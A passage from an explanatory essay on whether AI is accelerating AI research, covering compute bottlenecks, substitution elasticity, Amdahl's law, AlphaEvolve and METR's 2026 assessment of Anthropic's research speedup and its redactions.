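How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If chips become twice as expensive relative to researchers and σ is 1, a company that wants the most research for its money will use twice as many researchers per chip. If σ is 0, it will keep the same ratio, because an extra researcher is useless without more chips.

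The table shows research output, as a multiple of its starting level, for a hypothetical laboratory that gets many more AI researchers but no more compute for experiments. Labour and compute initially matter equally.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 4.3 | 266 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 |

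When σ is below 1, adding labour cannot raise output past a ceiling. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is twice the starting output, and ten times the labour brings the laboratory most of the way there. When σ is 1 or more, output has no ceiling, though each extra researcher may still add less than the last.

The same reasoning applies when compute is plentiful and human labour is scarce. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research capacity with unlimited compute cannot exceed

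human labour ÷ (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do half the tasks, research capacity can be at most four times what people could achieve alone. If AI can do 80% of the tasks, the limit rises to 25 times.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimates of σ for research at leading AI companies, and their two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a growing AI workforce could speed up research without a matching increase in chips. The other model accounts for the growing amount of compute that experiments on the largest AI models need. Its estimate of σ is about 0, so more AI labour may achieve little without proportionally more compute.

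The two models differ in whether they measure research compute by its total amount or by the number of full-size tests it can run. A company with ten times as many chips as before has far more compute for research, but it can run no more full-size tests if its leading model also takes ten times as much compute to train. Whether the loop dies down therefore depends on how often researchers need full-size tests. The data on research compute and wages were too limited to settle this, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

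A survey at OpenAI gives a reason to doubt that σ is quite as low as 0. The company asked researchers how much of their team's compute they would trade to keep leading coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. In a separate question about headcount, the median was 40%. If compute were the binding limit and nothing could replace it, losing 30% of it would cut research by 30%, even with the agents. The answers are hypothetical and cover only three months, but they suggest that agents can partly replace compute at the level of a team.

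### Gains that depend on larger training runs

The compute limit is more severe if researchers can recognise important improvements only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that this has often been true. While some improvements save the same percentage of compute at every model size, others save a larger percentage as models grow, so a test on a small model understates their value.

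Suppose a new method makes training a small model 1.1 times as efficient, and that this factor grows by a quarter with each tenfold increase in training compute. A researcher testing it on a small model would see a 10% gain and might reasonably drop it. With a million times more compute, the method would make training about 4.2 times as efficient.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that frontier companies have seen efficiency gains of tens of thousands of times, while developers of small models have gained much less. Cunningham and colleagues report these gains as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. If compute stopped growing, companies would lose some of the gains from existing methods and find it harder to discover new methods.

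This supports Chan and colleagues' doubt that historical estimates of r apply to a period of fixed hardware. If Cunningham and colleagues' calculation uses the small-scale rate of 1.5-fold a year, r drops from 1 to about 0.4 and k from 0.6 to about 0.2.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier analysis, reached a different conclusion. It tested whether new methods had changed how quickly performance improves with model size and amount of data, and found a negligible effect. Almost all the measured progress came from gains that did not depend on scale in this way. Gundlach and colleagues' result is therefore a serious possibility, but it is not yet settled.

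It also matters most if hardware stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. While this growth continues, companies can keep running larger experiments, and better AI helps pay for them by bringing in revenue and investment.

### Ways around the compute limit

AI researchers could make better use of the chips they have by testing ideas on small models first and saving large experiments for the most promising ones. If some gains grow with scale, the researchers could test each idea at several small sizes and estimate its effect in a large run. The estimates would sometimes be wrong, but AI could run and compare far more of these small tests than people have time for.

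AI could also choose experiments better. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement and better judgement raises this to one in five, the same chips produce twice as many improvements. This gain is also limited, since even perfect choices could produce only ten times as many. Present systems may be better at helping with experiments than at choosing them, because judging which ideas are promising is one of the harder parts of research.

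A more immediate gain comes from wasting less compute. Agents can rewrite slow experiment code and stop failed runs early. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. Better training methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, as long as the company doesn't use all the savings to train larger models.

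AI software has improved rapidly for years, but compute was growing too, so the record doesn't show how much slower progress would be without new chips.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, gives a broader reason to expect AI to get past these limits. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they solved a major open problem in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research is similar to this kind of mathematics because both have many easy gains for a very persistent researcher to find. Naam agrees that AI will become superhuman in fields where a computer can check answers quickly, including parts of programming. But AI research often lacks a quick check, because testing an idea may require an expensive training run.

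### A fading loop and one that has just begun

Progress can accelerate early on whether or not the loop later dies down. In the example of logarithmic returns, the second doubling came faster than the first even though the loop was going to slow down. A single boost to research effort can also speed up progress temporarily. With an r of 1, doubling research effort once eventually makes software twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been. When efficiency triples each year, that gain equals about eight months of progress, and the pace then returns to its earlier level.

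The clearest test would be to track a company's progress after its headcount and compute stop growing. Progress would slow as ideas get harder to find if the loop is fading, but would keep accelerating if the loop sustains itself. Companies are unlikely to stop adding chips for this test, so observers have to find other ways to separate the effects of AI help from those of new resources.

That is hard to do from outside. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports the criticism that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on compute, which is growing even faster. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But compute for experiments is a separate input that could also have contributed.

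Researchers could instead track how much each additional point of AI ability adds to research effort. If the figure rises from 9% to above about 15%, the loop is becoming self-sustaining, at least under Cunningham and colleagues' other assumptions. If it levels off or falls while AI keeps improving, the loop is fading. Measuring this effect would require better data than surveys of how productive staff feel.

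*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for testing such questions directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers would bring nearly as much progress as doubling both, compute is not the main limit.

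Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" that ends because AI can speed up only some parts of AI development. For example, if two steps in training each take half the compute and AI can improve only one, the whole process can at most become twice as efficient. There is also a limit to how much faster some code can get, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

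People who hold this view expect the largest gains first in work that takes little compute to check, such as making models run faster. If AI's contribution stays there, the spurt should end as those gains run out. If AI also starts to find better network designs, which take much more compute to test, the loop can grow further.

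## How far partial help can speed up research

The four views disagree about how much research speeds up overall when AI speeds up only some of its tasks. If the remaining tasks hold back most of the benefit, research should speed up little at first, then sharply when AI learns the last of them. If people can work around those tasks, most of the benefit comes earlier and any later jump is smaller.

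### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a program becomes when only part of it can run on many processors at once. The same rule applies to a research project. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. The part in brackets is the new duration as a share of the old one. The table applies the formula to a project that used to take 100 days.

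| Share of the work that AI speeds up | How much faster that share becomes | New duration | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 55 days | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 19 days | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 2 days | 50 times |

Partial help therefore achieves little while much of the work remains. In the first row, even if AI did its half instantly, the other 50 days of work would remain, so the project could become at most twice as fast. In general, the maximum speedup is 1/(1 − f). *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this limit to AI agents, treating routine subtasks as the part that agents can divide among themselves and novel ones as the part that needs a person. Adding agents doesn't speed up the novel part, but more agents can take on more routine problems in the same time.

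The limit becomes severe for very large speedups. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI eventually makes AI research about 2,000 times as fast. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* describes this as a bet that research can escape the limit. A speedup that large requires the tasks AI does not speed up to make up less than 0.05% of the original work. The scenario assumes AI that can do the best human researcher's whole job faster, so no task would be left at human speed. However, the speed of the chips would still determine how long a training run takes.

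By the same arithmetic, research could speed up suddenly. Suppose AI does 90% of the 100-day project a hundred times as fast, so the project takes 10.9 days. If AI then learns to do the last 10% equally fast, the project takes one day. A single new skill would raise the project's speed from about 9 times the original to 100 times, without a feedback loop or a new insight into intelligence.

When AI takes over a last task that made up a share e of the original work, and does it as fast as the rest, the speed of the whole is multiplied by

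1 + e × (s − 1)

Automating the last task causes a large jump only if that task was a substantial part of the work and AI is already far faster at everything else. If the last task is 10% of the work and AI is ten times as fast as humans, automating it almost doubles the speed of research. The same is true if the last task is 1% of the work and AI is a hundred times as fast.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, has improved AI training even though it is far from generally intelligent. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the most promising versions become the starting point for further changes. The method works only on problems where a computer can score the answer.

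One of those problems came from training Gemini. Training a neural network is largely matrix multiplication, and engineers have to decide how to cut each large multiplication into pieces that suit the chip. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent's solution made one important piece of this code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. On a three-month training run, that saves a little under a day. By Amdahl's law, the code must have taken up about 5% of the training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have cut training time by only about 5%.

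The saving in engineers' time was much larger, because days of automated experiments replaced weeks of expert work. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and it simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. These improvements help produce the next Gemini, and so the next AlphaEvolve, but they were far too small to set off a rapid feedback loop, particularly as each round took months.

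A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool in chip design. In two days, the agent found better rules for managing a computer's short-term memory, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Gemini would need about 69 successive 1% cuts in training time to match that. Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement than Google's, which specialists had already tuned. Both announcements are collections of successes, so they don't show how much a typical attempt gains.

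### Why the last step may be smaller

Suppose ten people in a laboratory each do one of ten equally large tasks, and AI takes over nine of them. If nobody changes jobs, the laboratory produces no more than before, because the tenth person works at the same pace. The entire gain would then come when AI learned the tenth task. But if the other nine people move to that task, the laboratory does it ten times as fast, so much of the gain comes before AI learns it. Amdahl's law assumes that people move in this way. Real laboratories will manage only some of this reassignment, since a good programmer may be poor at the work that remains.

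People can also change how they do the research. When code takes little time to write, a researcher can try three versions of an experiment instead of spending a week deciding which is best. How far this goes depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks that AI speeds up and tasks that it doesn't. Kwa gives a formula for a researcher who divides time between two kinds of work most productively. The formula reduces to Amdahl's law when σ is 0. The next table applies the formula to AI that is a hundred times as fast as people at the tasks it can do.

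| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 13 | 40 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 28 | 63 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The more easily tasks can substitute for one another, the more partial help speeds up research and the less the final step adds. That step multiplies the speed by 11 under Amdahl's law, by 3.6 when σ is 0.5 and by 1.6 when σ is 1.

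Kwa uses Anthropic's code output to estimate σ between coding and researchers' other work. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If σ were 0, extra code would be useless without an equal increase in everything else, so researchers would have no reason to write more than twice as much, but they merged eight times as much. Kwa thinks it is reasonable to believe that AI speeds up coding by a factor of less than 23 and that researchers still spend more than 17% of their time on it, which together imply a σ of at least 0.5. This is evidence against a strict bottleneck, but it depends on researchers choosing their work sensibly. If they write extra code because it has become easy and fun, the true σ could be lower. Substitution between coding and other work also doesn't guarantee that people can work around whichever tasks AI learns last.

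AI also tends to learn tasks gradually. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* ranks research tasks by how long they take a human expert and assumes that AI can do all those below a certain length. It uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, as a guide to that length. Its central estimate is that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If people start out doing half the work, three doublings reduce their share to 20%, 8% and then 3%. The maximum speedup under Amdahl's law rises from 2 times to 5, 12 and then 30 times.

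That is rapid progress, because the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, but there is no last task and no final leap. The estimate is rough. Other plausible values put the automated share at 30% to 73% per doubling, and half or more of the horizon's growth may come from larger training runs instead of better software. Ranking tasks by length is a bigger weakness, because a short task can be hard. For example, an expert may need ten minutes to decide whether a result is worth following up, while an AI that can program for a day may still be unable to do it.

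Finally, AI can be useful for a task before it can do the task reliably. If an AI's attempts succeed one time in ten and a computer can check them, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. AlphaEvolve works this way. The approach is impractical when each check requires an expensive experiment, and some work may need a level of quality that no number of attempts would reach. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* expresses doubt, for instance, that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

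### Uneven skills

The size of the final step depends on how much better than people AI has become at everything else by then. The gap could be large, because a system must be good enough at every part of a job to replace a person completely, and by the time it manages its weakest part it may be far ahead on the others. AI Impacts gives the example of driverless cars. By the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when they become common.

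AI Impacts has two replies to the argument that progress would jump when AI replaces human researchers. First, a jump should then happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, but such replacements are common and large discontinuities are rare. Second, new technology usually helps people before it replaces them. For example, cars will not suddenly get better at navigating when computers start driving them, because drivers already use computers to navigate.

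AI Impacts admits that the second reply does not cover every skill. A human driver can't borrow the speed of a computer that can't drive safely. This exception matters for research because speed is one of AI's main advantages. A researcher can borrow an AI's knowledge of the literature or its skill at finding bugs. But if an AI plans its next experiment in a minute and then waits until morning for a person to approve it, most of its speed is wasted. Removing the need for approval could speed up that project abruptly, even if the AI's judgement had improved only slightly. The reply is therefore strong for most skills, but not for speed in work that constantly needs a person's input.

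### Copies

Once a company has trained an AI system that can do the last task, it can run many copies. AI Impacts calls this argument "deployment scaling". A related version is that whoever can train a system can immediately run a great many copies, because training it takes much more compute than running one copy.

AI Impacts replies that nearly every product, especially software, is expensive to develop and cheap to reproduce, yet most cause no jump. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. In the same way, each copy of a new AI system replaces a slightly worse system. Copying can amplify a jump that has some other cause, but AI Impacts doesn't see how it could create one.

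This reply has become stronger since AI Impacts wrote it. AI companies now run large numbers of agents on their research, so a new model mostly takes over chips that its predecessor was using. The reply is weaker if the old model could not do the last task at all, because the old model may then score only slightly worse on tests but contribute much less to research.

The number of AI copies also determines how much automating the last task adds to research capacity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI workers running on a fixed number of chips, so each additional task that AI takes over leaves fewer chips for each task. Total research capacity can never exceed the people's labour plus the AI's. The table shows capacity as a multiple of what the people could do alone, using the paper's central value of 0.61 for σ.

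| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to 9 times the people's | AI labour equal to 999 times the people's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 80% | 9.2 | 52 |
| 90% | 10 | 206 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

Automating the last tenth of the tasks adds nothing when there is nine times as much AI labour as human labour, because there were already enough people to do those tasks. When there is 999 times as much, automating them raises capacity almost fivefold. The second case is closer to the AI workforce of millions that Chan and colleagues estimate for one leading company, provided that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems.

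*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also estimates whether the tasks only humans can do or the supply of AI labour is likely to be the tighter limit. Each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the ceiling set by human-only tasks about elevenfold, but makes AI labour only about 2.1 times as plentiful. In 80% of the paper's simulations, the supply of AI labour grows too slowly to keep up with that ceiling. This counts against a jump when the last task is automated, because a laboratory short of AI workers gains little from being able to give them one more task. The simulations leave out the compute that experiments need, and their inputs are very uncertain.

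### Speed on a task, output per researcher and the pace of progress

The speedup from AI can mean how much faster it makes a particular task, how much more each researcher achieves, or how much faster AI itself improves, which is the acceleration factor. People often treat these three quantities as the same. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code shows how much they can differ.

The eightfold figure measures the amount of code, so it is closest to the first quantity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

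Kwa estimates output per researcher from the eightfold increase in code and his assumption that coding took half of researchers' time. With a σ of 1, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The result changes little for other values of σ. When σ is low, coding and other work are hard to substitute for each other, so AI must have made coding extremely fast to produce that much code, which frees a lot of time for other work. When σ is high, AI must have sped up coding less, but the extra code is worth more.

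The estimate depends more on the code's value. AI may speed up routine code much more than code where mistakes have serious consequences, which would lower the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same job, the estimate falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Output per researcher is easy to misread. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a 2026 analysis from an AI safety group, defines the productivity gain as how much faster a company's staff would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. Estimating how much longer last week's work would have taken by hand can overstate this gain, because people use AI for many jobs they would otherwise have skipped. An engineer might use it to make a chart in ten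 minutes that wouldn't have been worth the day it took by hand. The share of work that AI does can also mislead, since staff may be far less than ten times as productive even if AI does 90% of the work. Making everyone twice as fast is worth more than doubling the number of staff, because the larger group would have to coordinate and would duplicate some work.

Getting from researchers' output to the pace of AI progress takes two more steps. Research also needs compute for experiments, which AI help does not increase. Redwood Research guesses that the pace of research rises with researchers' speed to the power of 0.55, so a speed of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Redwood also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster research does not accelerate. The acceleration factor is then

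⅔ × 1.8 + ⅓ ≈ 1.5

An eightfold increase in code thus speeds up progress by about 50%. Confusing the two measures can mislead companies when they set safety thresholds. Anthropic has used a doubling of the overall pace of its AI progress as a warning level. Kwa calculates that researchers must become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research, while Redwood calculates that doubling the pace of AI progress requires a factor of about 5.3.

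Both results depend heavily on the power of 0.55, which is a guess. Redwood also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those values, the same 2.8-fold gain per researcher gives an acceleration factor of 1.2 or 1.7.

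## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Outsiders usually have to judge the pace of AI research from the models companies release and what they choose to publish. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR much fuller access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

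### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published their findings on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

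The data went well beyond what Anthropic publishes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list, which includes test scores for unreleased models, past gains in training efficiency, headcount, training compute, staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents. Two Anthropic researchers who measure acceleration met frequently with METR's team. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

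METR had not expected a large acceleration. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment, explains that research has diminishing returns and AI progress depends on growing compute, so a much faster pace would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. By the end of the project, most of the METR staff working on it thought the pace had roughly doubled, though they still disagreed about parts of the evidence.

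### The size of the speedup

METR's main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines tests of very different difficulty into one scale, so it can be used to compare an early model that struggled with easy tests to a later one that gets nearly all of them right. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

Since that month, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

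The result depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so METR's overall judgement is less precise than the confidence interval. METR thinks Anthropic's pace is about twice what it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence comes from models that the public has never used. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models also rule out a single step up at Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from 2026, with no other change of rate. He says someone who looked only at public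 models could argue for that pattern.

"Twice as fast" here means twice as many index points per year. The index has no natural unit, so nobody knows whether ten points near the top represent as much improvement as ten points near the bottom. The finding also applies only to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. For both reasons, the models' usefulness may not be growing twice as fast.

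### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is more confident that training compute did not start growing faster in a way that could explain the speedup, though larger training runs still contribute to progress. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

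If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it adds 0.72, for an acceleration factor of about 1.7. The rough conversion from Anthropic's code output gave 1.5, with a range from 1.2 to 1.7. The two estimates agree reasonably well, especially since the code figure dates from the second quarter of 2026, before Anthropic finished its newest models. But this is not strong confirmation, because the conversion relies on a guess about how research speed depends on researchers' speed.

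The factor of 1.7 is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI. A comparison with no AI help would give a somewhat higher number.

METR's interviews and the staff surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, though METR found them hard to interpret. Benchmark scores can show that progress became faster, but not why. To attribute the change to AI, METR had to rule out other causes and examine the research process itself, and Anthropic redacted much of that evidence.

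### What Anthropic kept private

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR submitted a full version of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing parts as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still state its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material.

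Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though it is hard to say exactly how much.

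His argument is reasonable for a list of techniques that worked. It is weaker for the attribution to AI, because that is the conclusion the public most needs to check, and a rough breakdown might have revealed little. Readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR itself says is ideal. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even its own researchers and Anthropic's, who saw everything, were uncertain how to put it together.

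METR disclosed some possible sources of bias. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides compute between safety and capabilities.

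The published record suggests that Anthropic, if anything, understated its progress, although it was preparing to sell shares to the public and so had a reason to exaggerate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

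Anthropic had made a doubling its warning level, so even the trivial difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that July's models had already crossed that level. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

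### Whether the pace has really doubled

METR's own analysis is the most serious challenge to the figure of 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. Toby Ord also thinks the evidence points to about 1.4.

Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR gives for the gap. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated how good the company's AI was, which would make the later rise look too steep and mean that 1.4 is closer to the truth. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Their high scores would then distort the combined trend, and 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic. An acceleration of 1.4 means that the past year brought less than five months of extra progress, compared with nearly eleven months at 1.9.

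A related objection is that Anthropic was only catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders for a while, partly because it can learn from their work. This would also explain why Anthropic's trend bends more sharply than the trend for all developers.

But any boost from catching up should end once a company has caught up. The unreleased models are newer than anything Anthropic had on the market when it was behind, and adding them raised the estimate. METR also thinks it may have underestimated the acceleration, partly because there were signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. Catching up may therefore explain some of the rise since October 2025, but it explains the most recent part poorly.

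The estimated speedup also depends on the baseline. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. For example, if an index rose by 10 points a year in the first half of the baseline period and by 20 in the second half, its average pace would be 15. A later pace of 28.5 would then be 1.9 times the average, but only 1.4 times the pace just before the change. The second comparison is better for estimating how much difference AI help has made since autumn 2025, though it uses fewer models and is therefore noisier.

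Another objection is that benchmark tasks need answers that a computer or a language model can grade, and AI companies can train directly on such tasks. Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define.

Naam's figures for real research tasks at OpenAI suggest such a gap between benchmarks and real work, and the gap widened between June and October. The figures don't cover Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable data, but they are still a good reason not to conclude from METR's result that all of the models' abilities are growing twice as fast as before.

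The error could also run in the other direction, since METR, according to uncutnews.ch, saw evidence that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Saturation is another problem. When models get nearly every question right, a test can't measure further improvement, so the estimate depends on the few tests that are still hard. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

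None of these objections eliminates the acceleration, but together they make 1.9 seem to be in the upper half of the plausible range, at least for progress across the industry.

### An earlier acceleration from reasoning models

AI progress had already sped up once when AI assistants could not yet have been the main cause. In April 2026, Epoch AI published a study of four measures of AI ability, using data from 2023 onwards. Epoch fitted several kinds of curve to each measure and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit.

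Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics tests. On these three, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer) and one for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by a trend about two to three times as steep as that of the other models.

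Epoch AI noted that, for any single measure, several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the data cannot determine a precise rate of growth. A smooth curve that bends upwards can look much like two straight lines when there are only a few dozen models to plot.

The study shows that a new training method can speed up progress without any feedback from AI to AI research. Matheus Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index began at least 18 months before AI gave researchers useful help with coding. He thinks companies may be seeing a temporary acceleration as they scale up methods that at first used very little compute. While such a method uses a tiny part of a company's compute, it can improve quickly because the company can increase the method's compute tenfold several times. Once the method uses a large part, its compute can grow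 only as fast as the company's total.

This explains the acceleration in 2024 well, but it works less well for the one METR measured. The first reasoning models came out in late 2024, within METR's earlier period, so their effect is already part of the baseline. METR also had figures for training compute in each domain, including reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produces reasoning models. It could therefore see a shift of compute towards reinforcement learning that outsiders could not. Still, METR said that other factors mattered in late 2025, so the effect Popst describes could explain part of the acceleration.

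### Why staff report much larger gains

Anthropic's employees give far higher estimates than METR. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's most capable unreleased model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In March 2026, the estimate was about four times.

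The various figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 12 times | Staff's own estimate of their productivity, October 2026 |
| 8 times | Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 |
| 2.5 times | Kwa's central estimate of output per researcher, second quarter of 2026 |
| 1.9 times | Rise in the pace of progress on Anthropic's index since October 2025 |
| About 1.7 times | The part of that rise due to AI, if METR's 80% is right |

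Much of the gap between the top and bottom of the table is to be expected. On Redwood Research's rough assumptions, staff would have to become about 3.7 times as productive to speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, because experiments still need compute and larger training runs contribute separately. A true twelvefold gain in staff productivity would speed up progress by a factor of about 2.9, which is near the top of METR's range. The poll results are therefore not absurd, but they are probably too high.

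METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Infobae reports that respondents put little effort into their answers, and that a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. An average can also hide how much people differ. If nine people report a fivefold gain and a tenth reports a 75-fold gain, the mean is 12-fold, more than double what nine of the ten reported.

An earlier Anthropic survey found a median gain of 2 times among heavy users and a mean of over 3 times, according to a post in a LessWrong thread started by wunan. Another participant in the thread did not believe the numbers, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR raised similar concerns in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, objecting to the staff survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing.

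Code output can also overstate the gain from AI, because the extra code may go into testing less promising ideas. One reader of Kwa's analysis of the eightfold rise described a team that can now test product ideas much faster, but finds good ones about as often as before. Testing more ideas still produces more good ones if each has the same chance of being good, but the extra tests yield less and less if the team had already tested its most promising ideas.

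### The trial that made people distrust self-reports

METR's doubts about such answers come largely from its own experiment. In a trial published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

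The result is out of date as a measurement of AI, because the programmers used models from early 2025. It is still the clearest evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI sped up or slowed down their own work, even immediately after doing it. One likely reason is that working with AI takes less effort, and people may mistake less effort for less time.

The error in that trial was large, but too small to account for all of the speedup reported in Anthropic's polls. The programmers thought they had needed 80% of the usual time when they had needed 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce a reported gain of 12 times to about 8. Other distortions, such as counting work that nobody would have done by hand, would have to account for the rest.

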